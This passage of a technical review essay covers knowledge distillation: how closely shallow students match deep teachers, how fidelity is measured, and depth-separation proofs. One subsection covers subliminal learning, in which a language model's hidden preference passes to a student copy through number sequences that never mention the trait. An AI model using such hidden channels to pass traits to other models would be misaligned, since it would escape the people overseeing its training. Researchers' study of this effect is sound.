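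The students picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. Out of about 200,000 background jets, the best teacher wrongly accepted roughly 310. The ten-block transformer trained on labels accepted 211 of those, plus 303 that the teacher had correctly rejected. After distillation, it accepted 235 of the teacher's mistakes and 100 others. Distillation therefore increased the mistakes it shared with the teacher by 24 and reduced its other mistakes by 203.

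These mistakes came from the particular teacher and not just from jets that are hard for every network to classify. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had accepted it.

The distilled student's score of 604 was close to the teacher's 644, but the two networks made quite different mistakes. Of the 335 jets the student wrongly accepted, the teacher rejected 100, and the student rejected about 75 that the teacher accepted. The student approximates the teacher's function well, but differs from it noticeably on the difficult jets. The output was also easy to copy, because with two classes the soft target is a single probability.

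### Language and robot models with fewer layers

Studies of larger transformers usually initialize the student with some of the teacher's layers. This makes the student much better but the result harder to interpret.

Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 12-layer language models into students with nine, six and three layers. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The teacher got 84.5% right. Students initialized from its layers and trained to copy its outputs got 84.2% with nine layers, 82.1% with six and 77.4% with three.

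When the three-layer student started from random weights, it scored 63.2%, compared with 77.4% when it started from layers copied from the teacher. On English–Romanian translation, its score fell from 22.4 to 8.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Both versions had the same capacity and the same teacher, so the failure came from training. Someone who had tried only random starting weights could easily have concluded that three layers were too few. The copied layers also contained what the teacher had learned from a large body of general text, which the much smaller transfer set couldn't replace. The better student is therefore evidence that a good three-layer network exists, but not that one could train it without the large network.

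Yu and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's hidden layers, as in *FitNets*. This usually helped, but it hardly mattered which teacher layer each student layer matched. When students started from copied weights, matching in the normal order gave 79.7% on the sentence task and matching in reverse order gave 79.2%. They found that the different teacher layers lie in roughly the same direction from the student's position, so matching any of them moves the student the right way. This suggests that the extra targets make training easier without teaching the student the teacher's sequence of steps.

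In *Shallow-π*, Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026) shortened robot-control transformers from 18 layers to nine, six or four. On simulated tasks, the 18-layer teacher succeeded about 96% of the time. A six-layer student succeeded 94.6% of the time when it learned from the teacher's outputs and attention patterns, and 93.0% when it learned only from recorded robot actions. Both students started from the teacher's layers, so 93.0% isn't the success rate of a six-layer network trained without a large one. Skipping more than three of the original layers without further training made the success rate collapse.

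The loss was uneven across tasks. For one of the two teachers, reducing the depth to six layers left success on tasks about spatial arrangement roughly unchanged (97% and 98%) but lowered it from 92% to 85% on long tasks. On a real robot, however, the shallow student put a peg into a moving hole in ten out of ten attempts, while this teacher succeeded in seven. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to speed. The student took 110 milliseconds to respond and the teacher took 364, so the teacher was often acting on an outdated view of the scene.

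Wang, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation*, halved the depth of a larger language model, the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. The 16-layer students lost about four points on school science questions and six on a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy dropped sharply below 16 layers and was under 30% with fewer than five. But Wang and colleagues copied the first 14 layers of the 16-layer students from the teacher, froze them and trained only the last two. This is closer to deleting layers than to training a new network, so the results are weak evidence of what a five-layer student could learn.

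### One block applied many times

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer*, distilled an image generator with 28 blocks and 675 million weights into a student with one block and 4.3 million weights. This sounds like the shallowest possible transformer, but the student runs its block repeatedly:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + G(h_k, \tau_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the student's internal state after $k$ steps, $G$ is the block, and $\tau_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far through the process the student is. During training, the student's successive states have to match the outputs of teacher layers at evenly spaced depths, and its final output has to match the teacher's.

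Each step needs the result of the step before it, so the student is still a deep network in terms of sequential computation. Its layers share their weights, which saves storage but doesn't remove any steps. Wei and colleagues don't give the number of steps, so it is unclear how much shallower the student is than its teacher. The student also has fewer weights because it is a third as wide as its teacher, which by itself makes a block about nine times smaller.

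The student quickly previews 100 random starting points, and the teacher then generates the final image from the most promising one. Wei and colleagues don't score the student's own images.

Language models that run the same blocks repeatedly give a much better measure of how much additional steps help. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports three such comparisons at different model sizes, all trained without a teacher. In the largest, the looped model has 1.6 billion weights in total and four distinct blocks. It runs the middle two blocks five times, for 12 steps in all.

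| Network | Distinct blocks | Steps | School mathematics problems | Average of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks, no loop | 4 | 4 | 7.2% | 51.1% |
| Four blocks, looped | 4 | 12 | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Twelve blocks, no loop | 12 | 12 | 48.8% | 61.5% |

Repeating the same blocks gave 98% of the improvement that came from having twelve different ones on the mathematics problems, and 86% on the other tests. The looped model took nearly three times as much computation to train as the four-block model because it runs more steps. The twelve-block model took about as much as the looped one.

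Huang and colleagues then tried to remove some of the steps by distillation. They trained a two-block student to predict, in one pass, the state that the teacher's loop reaches after five rounds. The student only read the question, and the teacher still wrote the answer with all of its steps, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 47.9% to 32.9%. Stopping the teacher's loop after two rounds while it read the question gave 33.1%, so on these problems the student did no better than stopping the teacher early. The student had only a quarter of the teacher's training data, and more data might help. But on the seven other tests, the student lost more points as the model grew, from 1.0 point at 100 million weights to 4.5 points at 1.6 billion.

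### Tasks that suit shallow students

These studies differ in their teachers, sizes and scores, so they can't isolate the effect of any one feature of a task. Still, the shallow students that did well had some things in common.

Shallow students can do well when each number in the input has a fixed role. On TIMIT, where a student with one hidden layer equalled a three-layer network, the sound to identify is always in the middle of a short window. Urban and colleagues note that convolution matters less there than it does for images, where an object can be anywhere. Tables are an even clearer case, because each column always means the same thing. In *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026), students made of 300 small decision trees, with no neural network layers, kept 97–98% of the AUC of large networks for tabular data. Small fully connected networks kept 92–94%. (These percentages slightly overstate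 the students' performance, since random guessing already has an AUC of 0.5.) *MEDAL* (2026) reports that relatively shallow networks were enough to copy a teacher's map of a dataset, in which each data point has a position in a few dimensions. Adding layers without adding weights helped little.

When the input lacks this fixed arrangement, a small student needs a design suited to the input. Adding one convolutional layer improved the largest one-hidden-layer student by over 17 points on CIFAR-10. The relativistic design allowed a jet student with 1,800 weights to learn from its teacher, which a plain transformer of similar size could not do. With the right structure, a student doesn't have to use its few weights to learn, for example, that a wheel is the same object wherever it appears in a picture.

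How much depth a student needs probably depends mostly on how many steps the task requires in sequence. Classifying a jet takes a single decision, and most of the benefit of depth came from the first three or four blocks. School mathematics problems require intermediate results, and on these the four-step language model failed almost completely, while a twelve-step model with the same number of weights did well. The robot students' losses on long tasks may have a similar cause, although Jeon and colleagues didn't test this.

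## How closely students agree with their teachers

A student and teacher that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, because they may be wrong about different ones. On 1,000 test images, they give the same answer every time if they make the same 100 mistakes, but only 800 times if they never get the same image wrong.

Networks trained separately usually fall somewhere in between. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compares networks that have the same design and training data but different random seeds, and reports that two of them disagree on about as many test inputs as each gets wrong. Two such networks with 90% accuracy would agree on about 90% of inputs without either copying the other. So if a student and teacher with 90% accuracy also agree on 90% of inputs, that isn't evidence that the student has copied anything specific to its teacher.

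### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs for which both networks give the highest probability to the same class:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_{i,k} = \arg\max_k q_{i,k}\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, $p_{i,k}$ and $q_{i,k}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to class $k$ for input $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two top classes match and 0 if they don't. The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier, averaged over the test inputs:

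$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

Agreement and divergence can each miss a difference that the other reveals. In the earlier cat example, the student that swapped the probabilities of fox and rabbit had a divergence of 0.41, but it still agreed with its teacher because both networks gave cat the highest probability. If a teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the student gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the networks disagree, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

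The average divergence can also mislead when researchers compare figures from different tasks. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most likely next token changed in 802 copies of 19 language models, altered by methods such as rounding weights, deleting weights and removing layers. Felicio then compared copies from different models and texts, in pairs whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. In 11% of pairs, the copy with the lower divergence had more changed tokens. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, ranked the copies in the wrong order in only 1% of pairs. When a small change to the logits doubles, total variation roughly doubles but the divergence roughly quadruples, so a few heavily altered tokens can dominate the average divergence.

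### Agreement on digits and photographs

Much of the later work on fidelity builds on *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021). In its main experiments, students learned from the teacher's outputs without hard labels, so the training loss measured only how closely they matched the teacher.

In an easy first test, a small convolutional network, the teacher, learned from just 200 MNIST digits and reached 84–86% accuracy. A student of the same design then learned to copy the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test images. The teacher was wrong about roughly 15% of them, so the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes too, which means that the two networks computed nearly the same function,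 at least on images of digits.

Students agreed with their teachers much less often on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student had the same architecture, a 56-layer version of a widely used convolutional design called ResNet. Even when trained with 50,000 extra images from a generative model, the student agreed with the teacher on less than 80% of the test images.

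Stanton and colleagues then used an ensemble of five such networks as the teacher and tried many ways of altering the training images. The best method blended pairs of photographs, had the teacher label the blends, and used a temperature of 4, which gave about 86% agreement. Only flipping and cropping the photographs at the same temperature gave 84.5%.

Even 86% overstates how much the student copied from this particular teacher. Agreement tends to rise with accuracy, whether or not one network has copied the other. For example, networks with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, while networks with 55% and 95% accuracy can't agree on more than 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students in the same way but with a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so much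 of the agreement must have come from learning the task well. On other tasks, students can copy more from their particular teacher. The jet students of Agarwal and colleagues, for example, picked up some of their own teacher's mistakes.

Larger images and text gave similar results:

| Task | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
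| ImageNet | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Students of single networks were slightly more accurate than their teachers, so they cannot have copied them exactly. Ensembles of five networks were easier to copy, although one might expect their combined function to be more complicated. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes.

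### Why students fall short of their teachers

A lack of capacity can't explain the low agreement between networks of the same shape, because the student could match its teacher perfectly by having the same weights. When the teacher was an ensemble, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. The problem also extended beyond ResNets, as students of another convolutional design, VGG, never got above 85% agreement on CIFAR-100.

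The transfer set was a more plausible explanation for the disagreement. A student might match its teacher on every training image and still differ on new ones, because many functions fit the same training images. Stanton and colleagues tested this by splitting the CIFAR-100 training images in half and training the teachers on one half. Students that copied the teacher's outputs on the other half agreed with the teacher more than students that copied its outputs on the half it was trained on, but they were less accurate. Using both halves gave the best results, but agreement still reached only about 85%.

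Students can disagree with their teachers even on the transfer set, the images used to train them, which suggests that the choice of images is not the main problem. With simple flips and crops, the 56-layer students nearly matched their teachers on these images. But when the transfer set contained rotated, upside-down or recoloured photographs, agreement on it fell to between 80% and 90%. When Stanton and colleagues combined all three alterations, a student with the same shape as its teacher matched it on only about 60% of the training images. Yet this combination produced better agreement on the test images than some alterations that were easier to fit. More varied images give the student more information about the teacher's function, but they also make training harder.

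To study the training problem by itself, Stanton and colleagues used a 20-layer ResNet as the teacher and an identical network as the student. They replaced batch normalisation, a standard component, because it can make two networks with the same weights give different answers. After 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, with no penalty on large weights, it agreed on 83%. The last 4,000 epochs added only about two points, and switching to Adam, another common training method, lowered agreement.

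They then started the student part of the way towards the solution:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the trained teacher's list of weights, $\theta_r$ is a random list of the same length, and $\theta_s$ is the student's starting point. When $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, the student converged to a poor solution and disagreed with the teacher on many images. Agreement reached nearly 100% when $\lambda$ was 0.375.

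A perfect solution therefore existed, but ordinary training found it only when the student started close enough. This strongly supports the earlier point that a student's failure is weak evidence about its capacity. Smaller students don't necessarily fail for the same reason, since they may also have too little capacity. Starting close to the solution is also of little use to them, because it requires a teacher with exactly the same arrangement of weights. The nearest equivalent is to copy some of the teacher's layers, as Yu and colleagues did with language models.

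### Whether closer copies are better students

Whether a student improves as it gets closer to its teacher depends on how good the teacher is. When Stanton and colleagues trained a student to copy a single CIFAR-100 network with the same architecture, adding generated images raised the student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the same images raised both, though accuracy rose only slightly. Among students of ensembles, the one that agreed most closely with its teacher was also always the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities best reflected how often it was right.

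Students also differ from their teachers in systematic ways. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the two networks' confidence on each input in more than 20 image and language settings. On images where the teacher had low confidence, the student often had even lower confidence. In most of the language settings, the student had even higher confidence where the teacher's was high. This happened with students of the same shape as their teachers, and often on the training examples.

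Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to how gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to learn the strongest patterns first. In linear regression, training for a time $t$ captures a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern, where $\lambda$ now stands for the pattern's strength. A student can only learn from what its teacher captured, so the two fractions multiply. If the teacher captured 95% of a strong pattern and 26% of a weak one, a student that trains for the same time captures about 90% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one. When the weak patterns are mostly noise, the student benefits from learning less of them. The proof covers only linear models, but Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same tendency in simple experiments with neural networks.

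Agreement seems to matter more when data are scarce. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers, although agreement never reached 100%.

Training for much longer can close the gap in accuracy. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) gave the teacher and student the same altered images for far more epochs than usual. A 50-layer student reached the accuracy of a much larger 152-layer teacher on every dataset they tried. They describe this as matching functions, but their evidence is equal test scores, which can't establish whether the students also agreed closely with their teachers.

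*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found only a weak relation between agreement and student performance in language models. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. The study measured how often a student gave the same final answer as its teacher and how closely the wording of its reasoning resembled the teacher's. Small students of a 14-billion-weight teacher gave the same answer on 89.1% of the questions in one arithmetic set and 94.5% in another. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since two models that both answer an easy question correctly must agree.

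Across six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the students in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.) Only the two most negative correlations were statistically significant. On eight sets of commonsense questions, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. Similarity of reasoning predicted performance no better.

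It isn't clear what "performance" means in these correlations. Ramesh and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.66 between "performance" and the student's size, which their discussion describes as a correlation between size and improvement from distillation. If "performance" means improvement in the agreement figures too, they show that students that agreed more with their teachers didn't gain more from distillation. This would be a weaker finding than no relationship between agreement and accuracy, because a student that was already good has little left to gain.

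A student can evidently depend on the quality of its teacher's outputs without closely reproducing them. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's logits, the mathematics score of a student with half a billion weights fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

Stanton and colleagues also tried starting the student from the weights that the teacher had before it was trained, which made no measurable difference. Over ten trials, these students agreed with their teacher on 77.1% of the test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other random weights.

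In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that seems to contradict this result. They gave a language model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second model acquired the same preference, although its training data contained no references to animals. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and did not find it between models with independent starting weights.

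They also produced a version with MNIST, which is easier to compare with Stanton and colleagues' experiment. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten digit outputs, and the student then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs. A student that matched three extra outputs classified over 50% of the test digits correctly, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

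Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with random noise as the transfer set. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights scored 75.2%, while those with different starting weights scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing. The effect depended on training the layers before the outputs, since the student learned nothing about digits when Li and colleagues froze those layers.

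The usual explanation considers the student's first training step. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be a matrix that records how much each extra output responds to a small change in each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's extra outputs have changed by about $J\Delta$. A student with the same starting weights reduces its squared error by changing its weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

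$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never starts by moving away from what the teacher learned, even if the outputs it matches seem irrelevant. The argument is exact only for very small changes. It also fails if the networks start from different weights, because the student's error then comes largely from the random difference between their starting points.

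The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Stanton and colleagues' students learned from the teacher's class probabilities for real photographs, which are informative whatever weights the student starts with. In the MNIST version of subliminal learning, only the shared starting weights connect the extra outputs to the digits, so the effect of sharing them is easy to see. That effect does not amount to high fidelity, since the best students in Li and colleagues' tests scored about 83%, below their teacher.

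The language-model version has another advantage because both networks start from the same pretrained model. The teacher's extra training is usually brief, so the student probably starts fairly close to the teacher's final weights. This starting point is more like the one in Stanton and colleagues' successful experiment, with $\lambda$ at 0.375, than the one that made no difference.

Later work has changed researchers' understanding of when subliminal learning occurs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested pairs of small language models with the same design and pretraining text. It measured the probability that each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers gave to the teacher's favourite animal, and compared this with the probability given by control students whose teachers had no such bias.

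| What teacher and student shared before the teacher acquired its bias | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the pretraining text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

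Shared starting weights therefore helped a lot but weren't necessary. In a second family of models, they gave no clear advantage unless the models also shared their pretraining text. Tang and colleagues even found some transfer between models of different designs. In the first family, made-up sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared preserved 40–92% of the effect, so part of the signal was in those frequencies.

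The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. This addition is a product of two narrow matrices, like Ba and Caruana's bottleneck. In one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. The original model named them in 9%. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it when they did the same, so this limit doesn't hold for every model and setting.

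### Matching scores and matching functions

Saying that a small network approximates a large one can mean that it gets a similar score or that it gives nearly the same outputs. Ba and Caruana's tables and most later comparisons show only that the scores are similar. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a company that wants a cheaper speech recogniser doesn't need it to make the same mistakes as the old one.

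Other uses depend on fidelity to the teacher. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts the next few tokens and a large one keeps only those it accepts. If the large model always picks its most likely token, it keeps a draft token only when both models rank that token first, and it rejects any other token, even one better than its own choice. Fidelity also matters when someone studies a simple student to learn how a complicated medical model reaches its diagnoses.

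A smaller model can score about as well as the original while giving different answers, even when it is just the original with less precise weights. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that such language models often kept their accuracy because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) therefore argues that a similar score should not be the default evidence that distillation has worked.

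On the question of redundancy, most successful students therefore show that a smaller network can do the task about as well as a larger one, which is a weaker result than showing that it can compute nearly the same function.

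## What mathematics proves about shallow and deep networks

When a student fails to imitate its teacher, a shallow copy may still exist that training did not find. Mathematical proofs avoid this problem because they cover every possible setting of the weights, but they usually leave out training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates what a network can represent from what training can find, and most of the results below address only what a network can represent.

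### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko proved the universal approximation theorem, which concerns networks with one hidden layer. Take any continuous function $f$ of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, and any permitted error $\varepsilon > 0$. Then there is a width $w$, and a set of weights, such that

$$\Big|\, f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{w} v_i\,\sigma(a_i \cdot x + b_i) \Big| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x$$

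Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, and $v_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output.

A network with a single input shows why this works. Each rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative sums with zero, which adds one bend to the graph of the network's output. A network with enough units can therefore follow any curve with short straight lines. If the curve is never steeper than 1, ten lines keep the error to 0.05 or less.

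The theorem doesn't limit the number of units a network may need. Fitting a function of $d$ inputs at ten points along each input takes $10^d$ points, which is $10^{784}$ for an MNIST image. This method is crude, and many functions need far fewer units. But the required width can be exponential in the number of inputs, as Eldan and Shamir (2015) note in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Exponential growth means that each extra input multiplies the width by some fixed factor, which is much faster than polynomial growth such as $d^2$ or $d^5$. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the weights.

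### The sawtooth

A depth separation is a proof that some function needs far more units in a shallow network than in a deep one. The simplest example comes from Matus Telgarsky, who published it in 2015. It starts with the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Two ReLU units can compute it:

$$t(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

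A second layer with the same weights can take this output as its input. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the second layer's input goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so its output traces one tent while the input rises and another while the input falls. Each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces, and the graph becomes a sawtooth.

Ten layers with 20 units in total can compute a sawtooth with $2^{10}$ = 1,024 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, each unit adds at most one bend, so the graph has at most $m + 1$ pieces. Such a network therefore needs at least 1,023 units to compute the same sawtooth.

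Networks between these extremes are more relevant to distillation, where the student often has half or a third of its teacher's layers. A ReLU network with one input and $L$ hidden layers of $p$ units has at most $(2p)^L$ linear pieces. For a sawtooth with $2^{100}$ pieces, this bound gives the following minimum sizes.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 are enough | 200 |
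| 20 | at least 16 | at least 320 |
| 10 | at least 512 | at least 5,120 |
| 5 | at least 524,288 | at least 2.6 million |
| 1 | at least $10^{30}$ | at least $10^{30}$ |

About twice the minimum is enough in the middle three rows, because one layer with 32 units can replace five tent layers. Removing 80 of the 100 layers therefore requires surprisingly few extra units per layer, while going from ten layers to five multiplies the units per layer by about a thousand. Even for a function designed to need depth, a student with a fraction of the teacher's layers may be practical.

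A network with too few pieces can't copy the sawtooth exactly, and it can't approximate it closely either. If the network has 100 pieces and the sawtooth has 1,024, most of the network's pieces are straight lines across several teeth, so they miss nearly all of the ups and downs. Telgarsky proved a precise version of this: for every $k$, there is a network with about $k^2$ layers of constant width that no network with $k$ layers can approximate unless the shallower network's width is exponential in $k$.

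The sawtooth is also unusually sensitive to small changes in its input. When it has 1,024 pieces, each rises or falls with a slope of 1,024, so changing the input by about a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. A speech recogniser this sensitive would be useless, because slight noise would change its answer.

### One hidden layer or two

Eldan and Shamir proved a separation in which the deeper network has just one more layer. They use functions of many inputs, and these are much less jagged than the sawtooth. For every sufficiently large number of inputs $d$, there is a function $g$ and a distribution of inputs for which:

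- a network with two hidden layers can compute $g$ with a width proportional to $d^{19/4}$
- every network with one hidden layer of at most $ce^{cd}$ units has a mean squared error of at least $c$, where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$.

The function $g$ is approximately radial, meaning that it depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Two hidden layers suit such a function well. The first layer can approximate the square of each input coordinate. These squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer can approximate any function of that sum.

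In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output depends only on the input's position along one direction. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves of different directions and frequencies. After weighting by the input distribution, the transform of a network with $k$ units lies inside $k$ narrow tubes through the origin. Far from the origin, these tubes cover at most about a fraction $ke^{-d}$ of all directions. The transform of $g$ is spread equally over all directions and has much of its mass far from the origin, so the tubes can capture it only if $k$ is exponentially large in $d$.

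The theorem holds for almost any activation function and for weights of any size. But Eldan and Shamir don't give a value for $c$, so the theorem doesn't provide a minimum width for, say, images with 784 pixels.

Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, asked whether the difficulty comes from the number of inputs, $d$. The function in the 2015 proof jumps up or down on about $d^2$ thin shells around the origin, so it varies more rapidly as $d$ grows. They studied radial functions whose slope is never more than 1, on inputs within distance 1 of the origin. For any fixed error $\varepsilon$, one hidden layer can approximate these functions with a width polynomial in $d$. The 2015 separation had depended on rapid oscillation or, equivalently, on requiring more accuracy as $d$ grows.

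This result is of little practical help for shallow networks, because the bound on their width is $\exp(O(\varepsilon^{-9}\log(d/\varepsilon)))$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon^{-9}$ is already 512, so the bound is something like $d$ to a power in the hundreds, which is polynomial in $d$ but far too large to be practical. The exponent may be improvable, but the same paper proves that no bound can be polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

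Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in a paper also called *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, found a slowly varying function that needs two hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer cannot get the error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponentially large. However, the result uses an unusual input distribution, in which most inputs lie close to one of exponentially many separate points. Hsu and others had already shown that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any slowly varying function to a fixed accuracy when inputs are spread uniformly over a cube. Whether the second hidden layer is necessary therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the function.

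### Can training find functions that need depth?

A deep network can represent a sawtooth, but training might never produce one. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied this with fractals, which repeat the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. One example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for $n$ steps. The network has to tell whether a point lies in one of the $2^n$ remaining intervals or in a gap.

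A deep network can fold one half of the set onto the other, much as the tent map does, and then treat the two halves as one. To get every point right with 20 steps, 40 hidden layers of ten units are enough, while a network with one hidden layer needs over a million units.

How much this matters depends on where the examples are. Suppose half of the examples are in the set and the other half are in the gaps, divided equally among five steps. A network that recognises only the gaps from the first three steps is wrong on at most 20% of examples, so a shallower network can do fairly well. If all the gap examples come from the smallest gaps instead, a network that is too shallow does little better than guessing.

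Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that training is likely to fail in this harder case, even for a network deep enough to represent the set. Random starting weights put the network's bends in random places. After $n$ steps, the remaining intervals total only $(2/3)^n$ in length, so when $n$ is large, probably none of the bends fall inside them. The network's output is then a straight line across each interval that contains examples, and no small change in the weights reduces the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, so training doesn't change the weights.

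This proof requires an extremely fine set of inputs. For a network with ten layers of 100 units, it guarantees a 99% probability of failure only at about 45 steps or more. At 45 steps, the smallest gaps are around $3 \times 10^{-22}$. Ordinary 64-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, so a computer couldn't store these inputs in the usual way.

The experiments are therefore more informative about practical training. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five steps. When the gap examples were spread evenly over the steps, a wide five-layer network made almost no errors, and deeper networks were more accurate than shallow ones with the same number of weights. Accuracy fell sharply as more of the gap examples came from the smallest gaps. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the position of the examples made no difference once the network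 was wide enough.

They conjectured that gradient training of a deep network fails whenever shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for many more functions. If even very wide networks with two hidden layers can't beat a constant guess by a meaningful margin, gradient descent on a deep network of reasonable size leaves the loss almost where it started. The result covers a version of Telgarsky's sawtooth in which the network has to tell alternate intervals apart, so a deep network can fail to learn this function even though it can represent it perfectly.

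This could explain why shallow students can succeed even though depth separations exist. Teachers learn their functions through gradient training. If such training succeeds only on targets that shallower networks can partly approximate, then no teacher will have learned a sawtooth with a million teeth, and students will never need to imitate one.

But "partly" is a very weak condition. A shallow network meets it by classifying 51% of examples correctly when guessing gets 50%. The theorem therefore can't explain why Ba and Caruana's speech student closed 70% of the gap to its teacher. The shallow networks in the theorem can also be far wider than any practical student. The theorem removes an apparent contradiction, but it still allows depth to help a great deal. On CIFAR-10, for example, students with one convolutional layer did far better than guessing but never caught up with deeper ones.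 The same happened with the easier fractals.

The theorem also assumes that gradients are computed exactly over all possible inputs, while real training estimates them from small batches. This could matter, since Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that training on one example at a time can in principle carry out any efficient learning algorithm. The proof treats the number of inputs as fixed and doesn't yet cover ReLU networks. The theorem doesn't apply to Eldan and Shamir's function either, which networks with one hidden layer seem able to approximate slightly. Whether deeper networks can learn that function accurately is an open question.

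The condition is also not sufficient for learning. A parity function indicates whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A network with one hidden layer of modest width can represent any parity function. But Malach and colleagues show that no efficient method can learn parity functions using only approximate averages over the data, and most learning algorithms can be carried out using only such averages. So a small shallow network may exist for a task even though training on labels cannot find it efficiently.

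### How many layers a transformer needs

A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each output token. This limits it on problems where each step depends on the one before, and recent proofs show how many layers some of these problems require.

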